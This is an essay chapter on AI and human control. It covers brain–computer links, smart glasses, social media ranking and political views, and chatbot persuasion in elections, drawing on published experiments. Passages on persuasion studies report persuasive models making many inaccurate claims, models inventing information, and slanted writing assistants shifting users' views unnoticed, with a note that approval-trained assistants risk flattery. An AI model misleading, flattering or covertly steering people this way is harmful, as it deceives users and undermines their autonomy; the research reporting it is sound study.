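The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a link sending information into the brain would help healthy people little. They can already take in information quickly through their eyes, but making sense of it slows them down. To benefit from faster input, they would also need upgrades to the parts of the brain that do this, which include almost all of it, and that would amount to replacing the brain with an artificial one. If he is right, even the woman in the example, who spends most of her time reading and checking, would gain little from such a link. Bostrom also thought that healthy people could get most of the benefits from devices outside the body, without risking infection or bleeding in the brain.

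His objection applies to control as well as speed. If the machine interprets the information for her, the merged system may be very capable, but the machine is doing the thinking. She would be like the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model who has the right to decide but mostly approves what others propose.

A faster link could even reduce her control. Her adviser effectively decided 76 per cent of cases because she checked only 20 per cent of them. If a faster link brings her 1,000 proposals an hour instead of 100 and she still checks 20, she gets more done but checks only 2 per cent, and the adviser's share of the decisions rises to about 93 per cent.

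A device that can write to the brain also gives other people a way to influence its user. Some medical implants already write to the brain. Jiang mentions stimulation that produces a sense of touch and helps people control a robotic arm, and stimulators that treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. Nobody has shown that a device can insert a belief. Jiang doubts that one could insert a skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the hands and ears of the person who practised it. But a device might influence a decision without inserting a belief, by making a person slightly calmer or more impulsive at the right moment. Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease sometimes has such side effects.

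Someone could change where Otto went by altering his notebook, but to change where Inga went, they would have to operate on her brain. If Inga had an implant that could write memories, she would need only one operation, and whoever controlled the software could make later changes remotely. Merging with AI requires a similar ability to write to the brain, because if the link could only read from it, Inga would still have to take in the AI's answers through her eyes and ears at the usual speed. Improving the link's ability to give her the AI's thoughts would also make it better at giving her thoughts that somebody else had chosen.

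Even a link that only reads could shift power to the company behind it. According to Jiang, a powerful one could pick up words a person considered but didn't say, actions she prepared and then cancelled, and feelings she hadn't mentioned to anyone. A company could use these signals to predict which suggestions she would accept, unless a law on neural data prevented it. Jiang argues that a decoded signal should count as something she has expressed only if she selects and confirms it. This would protect her, but each confirmation takes time, so she would lose some of the speed the link was meant to provide.

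Neuralink's recent work shows why companies want such data. In October 2026 the company said it was using more than 50,000 hours of participants' recordings to improve its software (*Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, The News International). It adapted a model trained on one participant for another, leaving 99 per cent of it unchanged, and the adapted model worked better than the second participant's existing software. Participants may get a better cursor with less calibration as a result. But the company with the most recordings may also be able to offer the best implant, which would make it harder for users to find an equally good alternative.

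Altman's version of the fourth premise relies on shared interests instead of control, and it isn't obvious how a link would contribute to them. People would be fairly safe without a link if the AI cared about them, and a link wouldn't make an indifferent AI care. A link might help if the AI came to depend on its human partners, which by Emerson's principle would give them power over it. But it would depend on them only if they contributed something it couldn't get elsewhere, as people playing alongside chess computers once did. According to the first premise, such contributions will soon be rare.

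Altman's examples don't support his argument either. He wrote that the merge had already begun because "our phones control us", social media feeds determine how people feel, and search engines decide what they think. He also admitted that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms wanted him to do. If the early stages of a merge are like this, people need a reason to expect that the later ones will leave them with more control.

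### The best reply for merging

Supporters can answer that these objections compare merged people with people who are fully in control, but people who don't merge may not have full control either. If AI keeps improving, unaided people might understand less and less of what it does on their behalf. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes this case, arguing that it is hard to imagine how people will keep their grasp on the world without a closer fusion of humans and machines. Merging might then be the better option, even if it means losing some control.

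Supporters of merging could also argue that a link might help an AI understand what a person wants, instead of claiming that people need to send decisions faster. Jiang notes that implants can detect error signals, which the brain produces when something doesn't go as intended. An assistant that received these signals could recognize that it had misunderstood a user before the user complained.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this would increase the congruence between her preferences and the adviser's. If better signals raised it from 0.9 to 0.99 and the adviser still decided 76 per cent of cases, she would get something she wouldn't have chosen in about 0.8 per cent of all cases, down from 7.6 per cent. She would check no more than before and would still make decisions at 10 bits per second.

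This reply seems to me the most persuasive, because it holds even if the second premise is false. But a first reaction in the brain can differ from a considered judgement. A woman might feel a flash of annoyance at advice she would be grateful for an hour later. Companies that train assistants on users' approval already risk making them flattering, and using a signal that arrives before the user has had time to think could make this worse. The reply also depends on the signals going to a system that serves the user. It therefore supports building links that users control and can switch off, but gives them little reason to expect that a link alone would keep them in control.

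### Smart glasses and other worn devices

Someone who wants AI close at hand can wear it instead of having surgery. Glasses with a camera, a microphone and a small display can take in much of what the wearer sees and hears, and respond during a conversation. A phone can do many of the same things, but the user usually has to take it out and ask. Glasses are already in place and can offer prompts without being asked.

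Worn devices can be very useful to people with disabilities. Zheng and Meister point out that blind people need to know what is around them more than they need a stream of raw images. A computer can describe the important parts of a scene in ordinary speech, which they say was already practical in 2018. By contrast, people who received implants in the eye remained legally blind. Angle agrees that a spoken description is probably the more useful aid for now, but says it won't satisfy people who want to see their children's faces again.

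For other wearers, the slowness of human thought is a reason for caution. Zheng and Meister describe how people can follow only one conversation at a time and respond late to a second task while still busy with the first. When a woman's glasses display a suggestion that she ask a quiet colleague for his view, she has to read it while someone else is talking and may miss part of what that person says.

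The experiments with ordinary screens suggest how people might respond to such prompts. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants almost stopped admitting they didn't know once they saw unrequested advice, and Shaw and Nave's hurried participants followed wrong answers about as often as right ones. Glasses that give advice during a meeting combine both conditions, since the wearer didn't ask for it and has to respond quickly. However, these experiments used puzzles and questions about films, and a wearer may know her colleagues well enough to recognise a bad suggestion.

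She can also take the glasses off before the meeting. That is easier than having an implant removed, but she may not have much choice if her employer expects her to wear them.

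## What social media ranking does to political views

A social media feed is an AI add-on to attention. It selects what a person notices and leaves her to judge each post herself. She can't compare the feed with a question, as she could with an assistant's reply, because she didn't ask one. The feed also doesn't give right or wrong answers, so researchers can't plant errors in it as they did with chat assistants. Instead, they change the order of people's feeds and ask about their political views afterwards.

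### How software ranks a feed

Ranking starts with a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and usually some from accounts she doesn't. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how likely she is to respond to each post in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as sharing a post, replying to it or lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). The software typically multiplies each probability by a weight the company has set, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

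Suppose the pool contains two posts, one in which a neighbour explains the new rules on rent increases and one in which a stranger insults everyone who votes for the woman's party. If asked, she would say she wants more posts like the neighbour's and none like the stranger's. The weights and probabilities in the table are invented.

| Response | Weight | Neighbour's explanation | Stranger's insult |
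|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 12% | 4% |
| Share | 5 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 10 | 1% | 6% |
| Total score | | 0.32 | 0.69 |

The insult ranks above the neighbour's explanation because she is more likely to reply to it. If she replies to tell the stranger he is wrong, the software records the reply but not her reason. If its estimate of her chance of replying to such posts then rises from 6 to 8 per cent, the next insult will score 0.89. She may never scroll down to the neighbour's explanation, so the software collects no evidence that she would have liked it.

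The company could reverse the order without learning anything more about her. If it cut the weight on replies from 10 to 2, the explanation would score 0.24 and the insult 0.21.

### What people engage with and what they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether real feeds work like this example. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten posts a chronological feed would have shown, the most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in a mixed order.

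The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (0.24) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24). Participants felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17). When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (0.06), but they liked its political posts less than those in the chronological feed (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm.

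So the insult example fits political posts better than it fits feeds in general. The participants had to consider every post, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole.

People may engage with content that conflicts with their values. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held. They trace the mismatch to tensions in what people engage with. If they are right, predicting engagement more accurately won't bring feeds closer to users' values.

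### The 2020 election experiments

The audit measured reactions to single posts, which may not last. Academics working with Meta ran longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which some consenting users got a chronological feed for three months while others kept the usual ranking.

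People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. But their political knowledge and polarisation didn't change significantly. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) also found no effect on polarisation when users were shown less from sources that shared their politics.

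The experiment by Guess and colleagues was large enough to detect a change of about 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. By one estimate, affective polarisation in the United States grew about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or just under 0.03 a year. The experiment therefore makes a large, quick effect unlikely, but an effect too small for it to detect could still matter if it built up over many years.

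For part of the experiment, the chronological feed was also being compared with an unusual version of Facebook's algorithm. After the election, Facebook temporarily changed its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) show in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these measures reduced misinformation, and they criticise the original paper for not taking them into account.

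### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without the platform's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X, which had just changed its name from Twitter, let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of them had used the algorithmic feed, which was the default.

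The design therefore contained two experiments, one in which some people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and another in which some who had been using the algorithm switched it off. In the table, the first row is an average score out of 100 and the other rows are percentages of participants.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
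|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations overall, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 55th percentile of conservatism. Switching it off had no significant effect on these views, even though three times as many people were in that comparison. Neither switch significantly changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party. The conservative shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample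 was too small to be sure.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. By the end of the study, these participants' chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would probably have followed such accounts already, and turning it off wouldn't have removed them.

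The table fits this explanation. On every outcome, the people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from everyone else, while those who had just started using the algorithm resemble those who had used it all along and those who had just stopped. But people weren't randomly assigned to the feed they had before the experiment. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more often had a college education and used X more for news. The results held after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but a trait they couldn't measure, such as a desire for control, might have influenced both which feed people chose and how they reacted to a new one.

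The changes in what people saw were also uneven. News organisations produced 26.7 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3 per cent in the algorithmic one, while political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent, but liberal posts, at about a third, were still nearly twice as common. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) also found less news in the algorithmic feed, but thought the algorithm might moderate the politics of the news that remained. Both findings could be true, since much of the political content on X doesn't come from news organisations.

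### Moving hostile posts up and down

Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds, which differ in many ways. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of hostile political posts. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which scored political posts on eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence. The extension then moved posts with at least four of these signs.

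The ten-day experiment included 1,256 Republicans and Democrats during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days. They then moved the hostile posts down for some participants and inserted extra ones at random places for others. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds. Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

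People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points more warmly than their comparison group, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 points less warmly than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each effect with about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. The true effects could be much smaller or larger, as the plausible range for the warming is 0.15 to 4.06 points. The result was still about two points in each direction when Science published the study in 2025, according to Northeastern University.

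Participants also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling through feeds with fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points more while scrolling through feeds with extra hostile posts. These changes had faded by the final survey. The researchers measured feelings towards the other party only until the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the changes in those feelings lasted.

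### Why the results differ

What people had seen before the experiments probably matters more than how long the experiments lasted. Length doesn't explain the differences in results, since the three-month experiment found no effect on attitudes and the shortest one did. The Meta experiments took people off an algorithm that may already have influenced whom they followed, and X's users didn't respond to being taken off its algorithm either. Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether have found some political effects, which fits this explanation because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow.

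The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinions about current events but not in hostility between the parties, which may be harder to change. Piccardi and colleagues did change hostility, but they targeted the posts most likely to cause it.

X in 2023 also had a different owner from Facebook in 2020 and a more political audience. Other platforms may differ from both. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* used automated accounts to record what TikTok recommended, but automated accounts can't show how the videos affected people's opinions.

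All these experiments changed only a few people's feeds, so they could miss effects on public debate as a whole. If ranking rewards anger, politicians and journalists may write angrier posts, which people with chronological feeds will also see. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would make the debate less segregated, because users would spread their attention more evenly among the leading accounts they already follow. Researchers can see this effect only by analysing the whole network.

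### How much power ranking gives the owner

We can quantify these effects with Dahl's measure of power. Switching on X's algorithm raised the chance that a person had a negative view of Zelensky by 7.4 percentage points, so its power over that opinion was about 0.07. The chat assistant that gave wrong answers to puzzles had a power of at least 0.26 over the people who consulted it. Unlike those people, the feed's users hadn't asked a question, and the algorithm's effect on their view of Zelensky came on top of everything else they had heard about the war.

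Ranking affects the political agenda more than it affects opinions. X's algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news organisations, and users can't form a view of stories they never see. Facebook announced in 2021 that it would show people less political news. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that such a ranking change can alter the share of political posts in people's feeds immediately and for years.

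The evidence that owners use this power for political ends is weaker. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users and found that the algorithm gave disproportionate exposure to Elon Musk, the platform's owner. This may have been deliberate, but an algorithm that rewards engagement would also favour an account that so many people argue with. The algorithm also leaned right before Musk owned Twitter. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), which used a comparison group of nearly 2 million accounts with chronological feeds, found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied.

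In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, moving the hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they liked and shared posts, so a company could probably reduce hostility without losing much engagement. It could also increase hostility without most users noticing, since 74 per cent of participants said the extension hadn't affected their experience. By Lazar's test, this freedom very likely gives the company power over its users. The effect on any one person appears modest, but the company can change the feeds of millions of people at once.

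### Whether users' own choices matter more

Some researchers think the public blames algorithms for what people choose to read. In a 2024 review in Nature, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues conclude that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated in a small fringe strongly motivated to look for it. Studies of YouTube found that people often reached extremist channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had earlier feared that the site's recommendations led ordinary viewers to them.

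This is good evidence against the idea that feeds turn large numbers of moderates into extremists. It is a weaker defence of ranking in general, because people can only choose among the accounts they come across. Participants in the study by Gauthier and colleagues chose to follow conservative activists, but more of them did so because the algorithm had shown them those activists' posts. The changes in opinion also involved ordinary political questions, not misinformation or extremism.

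Choosing what to follow can still help. In an experiment in France and Germany, researchers asked 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users to follow either two reliable news accounts or two accounts that didn't cover news. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* found the benefits named in its title after only two weeks. But the researchers picked the accounts, so the experiment doesn't show what people would follow on their own.

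Users could also choose the ranking itself. The chronological feed is the simplest option, but on Facebook and Instagram it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. Milli and colleagues explored another option by selecting the ten posts each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. These posts were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm chose, and contained less hostility between the two sides.

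However, nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer posts came from people on that side. The woman in the earlier example would no longer see the stranger's insult to her party but might still see insults to his. If a ranking follows her stated wishes, she could have more control over her feed and still learn less from it about people who disagree with her.

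Milli and colleagues found a partial solution. When participants liked several posts equally, the researchers chose the least hostile ones instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility to the other side without showing participants more posts from their own side. But someone has to define hostility, and if the company does, users lose some of the control they gained.

The analysis was also only a simulation with about 20 posts per person, and participants never used the resulting feed. Even if they had preferred it in a survey, they might have gone back to their usual feed or never changed the setting. X's users could already switch to a chronological feed in 2023, but three-quarters of Gauthier and colleagues' participants were using the default.

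## AI assistants in political persuasion and political speech

Unlike a ranked feed, a chat assistant can answer someone's objections to a political post. It can also write to her representative for her. Assistants may therefore change what citizens think and how much citizens and politicians can say and get done.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant to take one side of a political issue from a list of 707. Participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 9.4 points further towards it than people who had no such conversation.

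Bigger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training mattered more, as two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point, although many people fear personalised persuasion most.

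Even a small model can be made persuasive. In one study, a small open-weight model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching one version of GPT-4o. A campaign could do the same on its own computers, so large AI companies may not be the only ones with this kind of persuasive power.

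The best predictor of persuasion was how many checkable claims a model made, and the most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. In the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions. A person talking to one of the most persuasive models therefore received about three times as many accurate claims as average (15.5 versus 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 versus 0.9).

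The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more convincing. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, suspects that models start inventing claims when they run out of true ones.

### Voters in real elections

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans discussed the election with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts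 the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Perhaps people are easier to persuade on a question they have hardly considered than on a familiar politician such as Donald Trump.

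In all three countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, despite instructions to stick to facts. A voter who knew this might still be unable to tell which claims were inaccurate.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

These experiments didn't show whether a good human persuader could have done as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders directly in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinions on British policy, compared with a non-political chat.

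| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice, after long careers of such conversations | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | Several rounds of competition | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with access to the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
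| AI | Written instructions | about 13 |

The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Elon Musk's complaint about the slow link between people and computers applies more to this contest than to most work with AI. But the debaters could not copy and paste, so they had to compose every reply on the spot. They might have done better with prepared answers, or face to face.

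Participants could hardly tell when a partner was misleading them. Their sense that the partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

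### From opinions to actions

Campaigns try to change what people do as well as what they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. By Dahl's measure, the model's power over signing was about 0.20, compared with 0.07 for the power of X's algorithm over people's opinion of Zelensky.

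Filling a chatbot conversation with facts about the issue changed opinions most, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. So chatbots may influence what people do largely by getting sympathisers to act, which threatens their autonomy less than changing their values would. This could still decide a close election if one side's sympathisers voted and the other's stayed at home.

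### How long the effects last

About a third of the persuasive effect in Lin and colleagues' experiments remained after a month. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month.

When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked their participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

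A single conversation thus has little effect after most of a year. A conversation would matter more in the last week of a campaign, or if people had such conversations regularly. Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

### Whether voters would listen

The most obvious objection to all these results is that the participants were paid, whereas a voter can delete a text message from a campaign, and most do. Participants in the 2025 British experiments were free to leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, which suggests they found the conversations interesting. But they had already agreed to take a survey, so this doesn't show that voters would start such a conversation in the first place.

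Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) address this objection in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* by including the cost of reaching voters in their estimates. A voter has to receive a message before she can accept it, and campaigns spend much of their money on getting her attention. In their experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of a human advocate or real campaign advertisements. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaigning, but they thought ordinary methods were still far easier to use on a large scale. Their chatbots ran on older models than those that beat the debaters, so the comparison might now favour AI more.

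If a campaign texts a million voters, 1 per cent of them talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot wins over one in ten of those, the campaign gains 1,000 votes. If two-thirds of those voters change their minds back before election day, it gains about 330. Either number would decide only a very close race.

Campaigns are trying bots that text thousands of voters at once in the style of a candidate and record what each voter wants, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). One supplier, Convos, trains its chatbots on a candidate's website and past remarks. Its co-founder told Deseret News (2026) that the product is as much a tool for voters as for campaigns, because anyone who gets a text can write back at any time during the campaign.

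The objection is much weaker for general-purpose assistants, because people use them voluntarily and sometimes ask about politics. If 300,000 of the million voters did so, and the assistant's slant changed the vote of only one in a hundred of them, it would change 3,000 votes, three times as many as the campaign's chatbot won. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why reach can matter more than persuasive skill. As Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out, a company that supplies AI to both sides can also decide which positions its models will argue for.

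### Opinions that arrive as writing help

An assistant can influence someone who hasn't asked for its opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one answer. Independent judges found that the posts shifted towards the assistant's slant, and so did the views the writers reported in a survey afterwards.

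In 2024 Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with about 2,500 people, writers' views again moved towards the assistant's, and most writers noticed neither the slant nor its effect on them. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the effect. The information in the suggestions couldn't fully explain the shift, so something about writing with them seems to have mattered.

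One possible explanation, from *Reactive Writers* (2026), is that people writing with AI stop searching their memories for ideas and instead judge and develop the ideas on the screen. The woman who had an assistant write to her landlord may never have asked herself what she wanted to say. Longer suggestions may also have more influence, according to research summarised in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), and her assistant wrote a complete letter.

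A chatbot that argues for a candidate changes opinions more than a writing assistant does, but the voter knows she is hearing an argument. Someone who writes with an assistant takes the resulting view to be her own. By Dworkin's standard, the writing assistant is the greater threat to autonomy because its influence bypasses her reflection. Warnings seem to be a poor remedy. Committing to a position before opening the assistant might work better, as it did with AI advice, but these experiments didn't test it.

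### Letters, comments and speeches

Writing help can also give people a political voice. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Legislators answered the AI's emails less often, but the difference was less than two percentage points. If a reply is a sign that a legislator took the email seriously, even this old model could help a constituent almost as much as a politically engaged student could.

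AI can also write political messages for someone with no constituents behind him. In 2019 a student, Max Weiss, used an older language model to write 1,001 public comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes. They made up more than half of the comments the authorities received, and people who tried to pick them out did no better than chance. Weiss then told the authorities and withdrew them. Fake comments predate AI-written ones, though. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 US internet rule were fake, and simple software had produced millions of them.

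Politicians use the same tools. In 2025, British MPs began opening speeches far more often with "I rise to speak", a phrase more common in America and in chatbots' drafts. Tom Tugendhat, an MP, mocked his colleagues for it in the House of Commons. The phrase is weak evidence of AI use, since MPs also copy each other, and it can't show whether an assistant supplied an MP's opinion or only the opening sentence.

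In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. He had chosen the aim, and his colleagues could have read the text and used their formal authority to reject it, but they didn't know its source when they approved it.

Some officials ask chatbots for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used them for a second opinion. The same year, New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Neither case shows that a chatbot changed a policy. Many countries require lobbyists to register, but voters usually can't see officials'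 conversations with chatbots.

AI may help outsiders more than people already in power, who have staff to write for them. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) expects AI to make the biggest difference to challengers in safe seats. Jason Palmer, for example, was a little-known candidate who campaigned with AI avatars and beat Joe Biden in the 2024 Democratic primary in American Samoa. He won by 51 votes to 40, which is too few votes to conclude that the avatars were responsible.

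A more ambitious proposal would have AI take part in politics on each voter's behalf. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* describes training a "digital twin" on a person's stated preferences so that it can act as her intermediary or assistant on far more questions than she has time for. If she never checked its answers, the twin would in practice have nearly all the authority over her political voice.

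### When everyone sends ten times the letters

Suppose a legislator receives 100 letters a week about rent control, 60 from tenants and 40 from landlords, and her staff have just enough time to read them all. If AI lets everyone send ten letters instead of one, she will receive 600 from tenants and 400 from landlords, and her staff will have time to read only a tenth of them. Tenants will still send 60 per cent of the letters, so neither side will have gained on the other.

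Her staff can still read only 100 letters, so someone or something has to choose them. A random choice would preserve the balance. But each side now sends at least 100 letters, so a filter could give her 100 from tenants, 100 from landlords or any mixture. Nobody had this power when the staff read everything. Whoever designs the filter now has it, and the filter might well be another AI system that sorts or summarises her mail.

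The result changes if AI isn't used equally. If only the landlords send ten letters each, their share rises from 40 to 87 per cent. If instead AI helps 60 tenants who had never written because they find it hard, and everybody sends one letter, the tenants' share rises from 60 to 75 per cent. AI therefore redistributes influence when it helps people who were silent before, but mostly just increases the number of letters when those who already wrote use it to send more.

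There is some evidence that less practised writers use AI. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated that AI had helped write about 18 per cent of the text in complaints to the US consumer finance regulator by late 2024, and slightly more in areas with lower levels of education. This doesn't show that using AI got people better results.

Letters that take little effort to write could also have less influence. Spending an evening on a letter used to show a legislator that the writer cared, whatever the letter's arguments. If she can no longer distinguish such letters from ones that took a minute, she may discount them all, including those from people who don't use AI. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats this kind of problem as separate from changes to the text, because AI can alter how readers see a writer even when the writer agrees with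 every word.

The legislator could respond by counting people instead of letters, which would require checking that each sender is a real constituent. Or she could rely more on meetings and phone calls. Meetings are harder to flood using AI, but they favour people with spare time and people she already knows, so the tenants who had just begun to be heard might go unheard again.

### One adviser for millions

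The legislator may also find that the letters have become more alike. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) states its main finding in its title. Similar wording doesn't prove similar opinions, but people fear that opinions could also converge if a few models advise millions. Convergence isn't inevitable. In Padmakumar and He's experiments on argumentative essays, summarised in *When Stereotypes GTG*, how similar the essays became depended on how varied the assistant's suggestions were.

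Assistants can also correct mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans each discuss with ChatGPT a misconception they held about economic policy. The conversations reduced these misconceptions, but the effect was 28 per cent weaker when participants received a short message saying that the model was biased against their party. In other experiments, researchers have used chatbots both to reduce and to increase belief in conspiracy theories.

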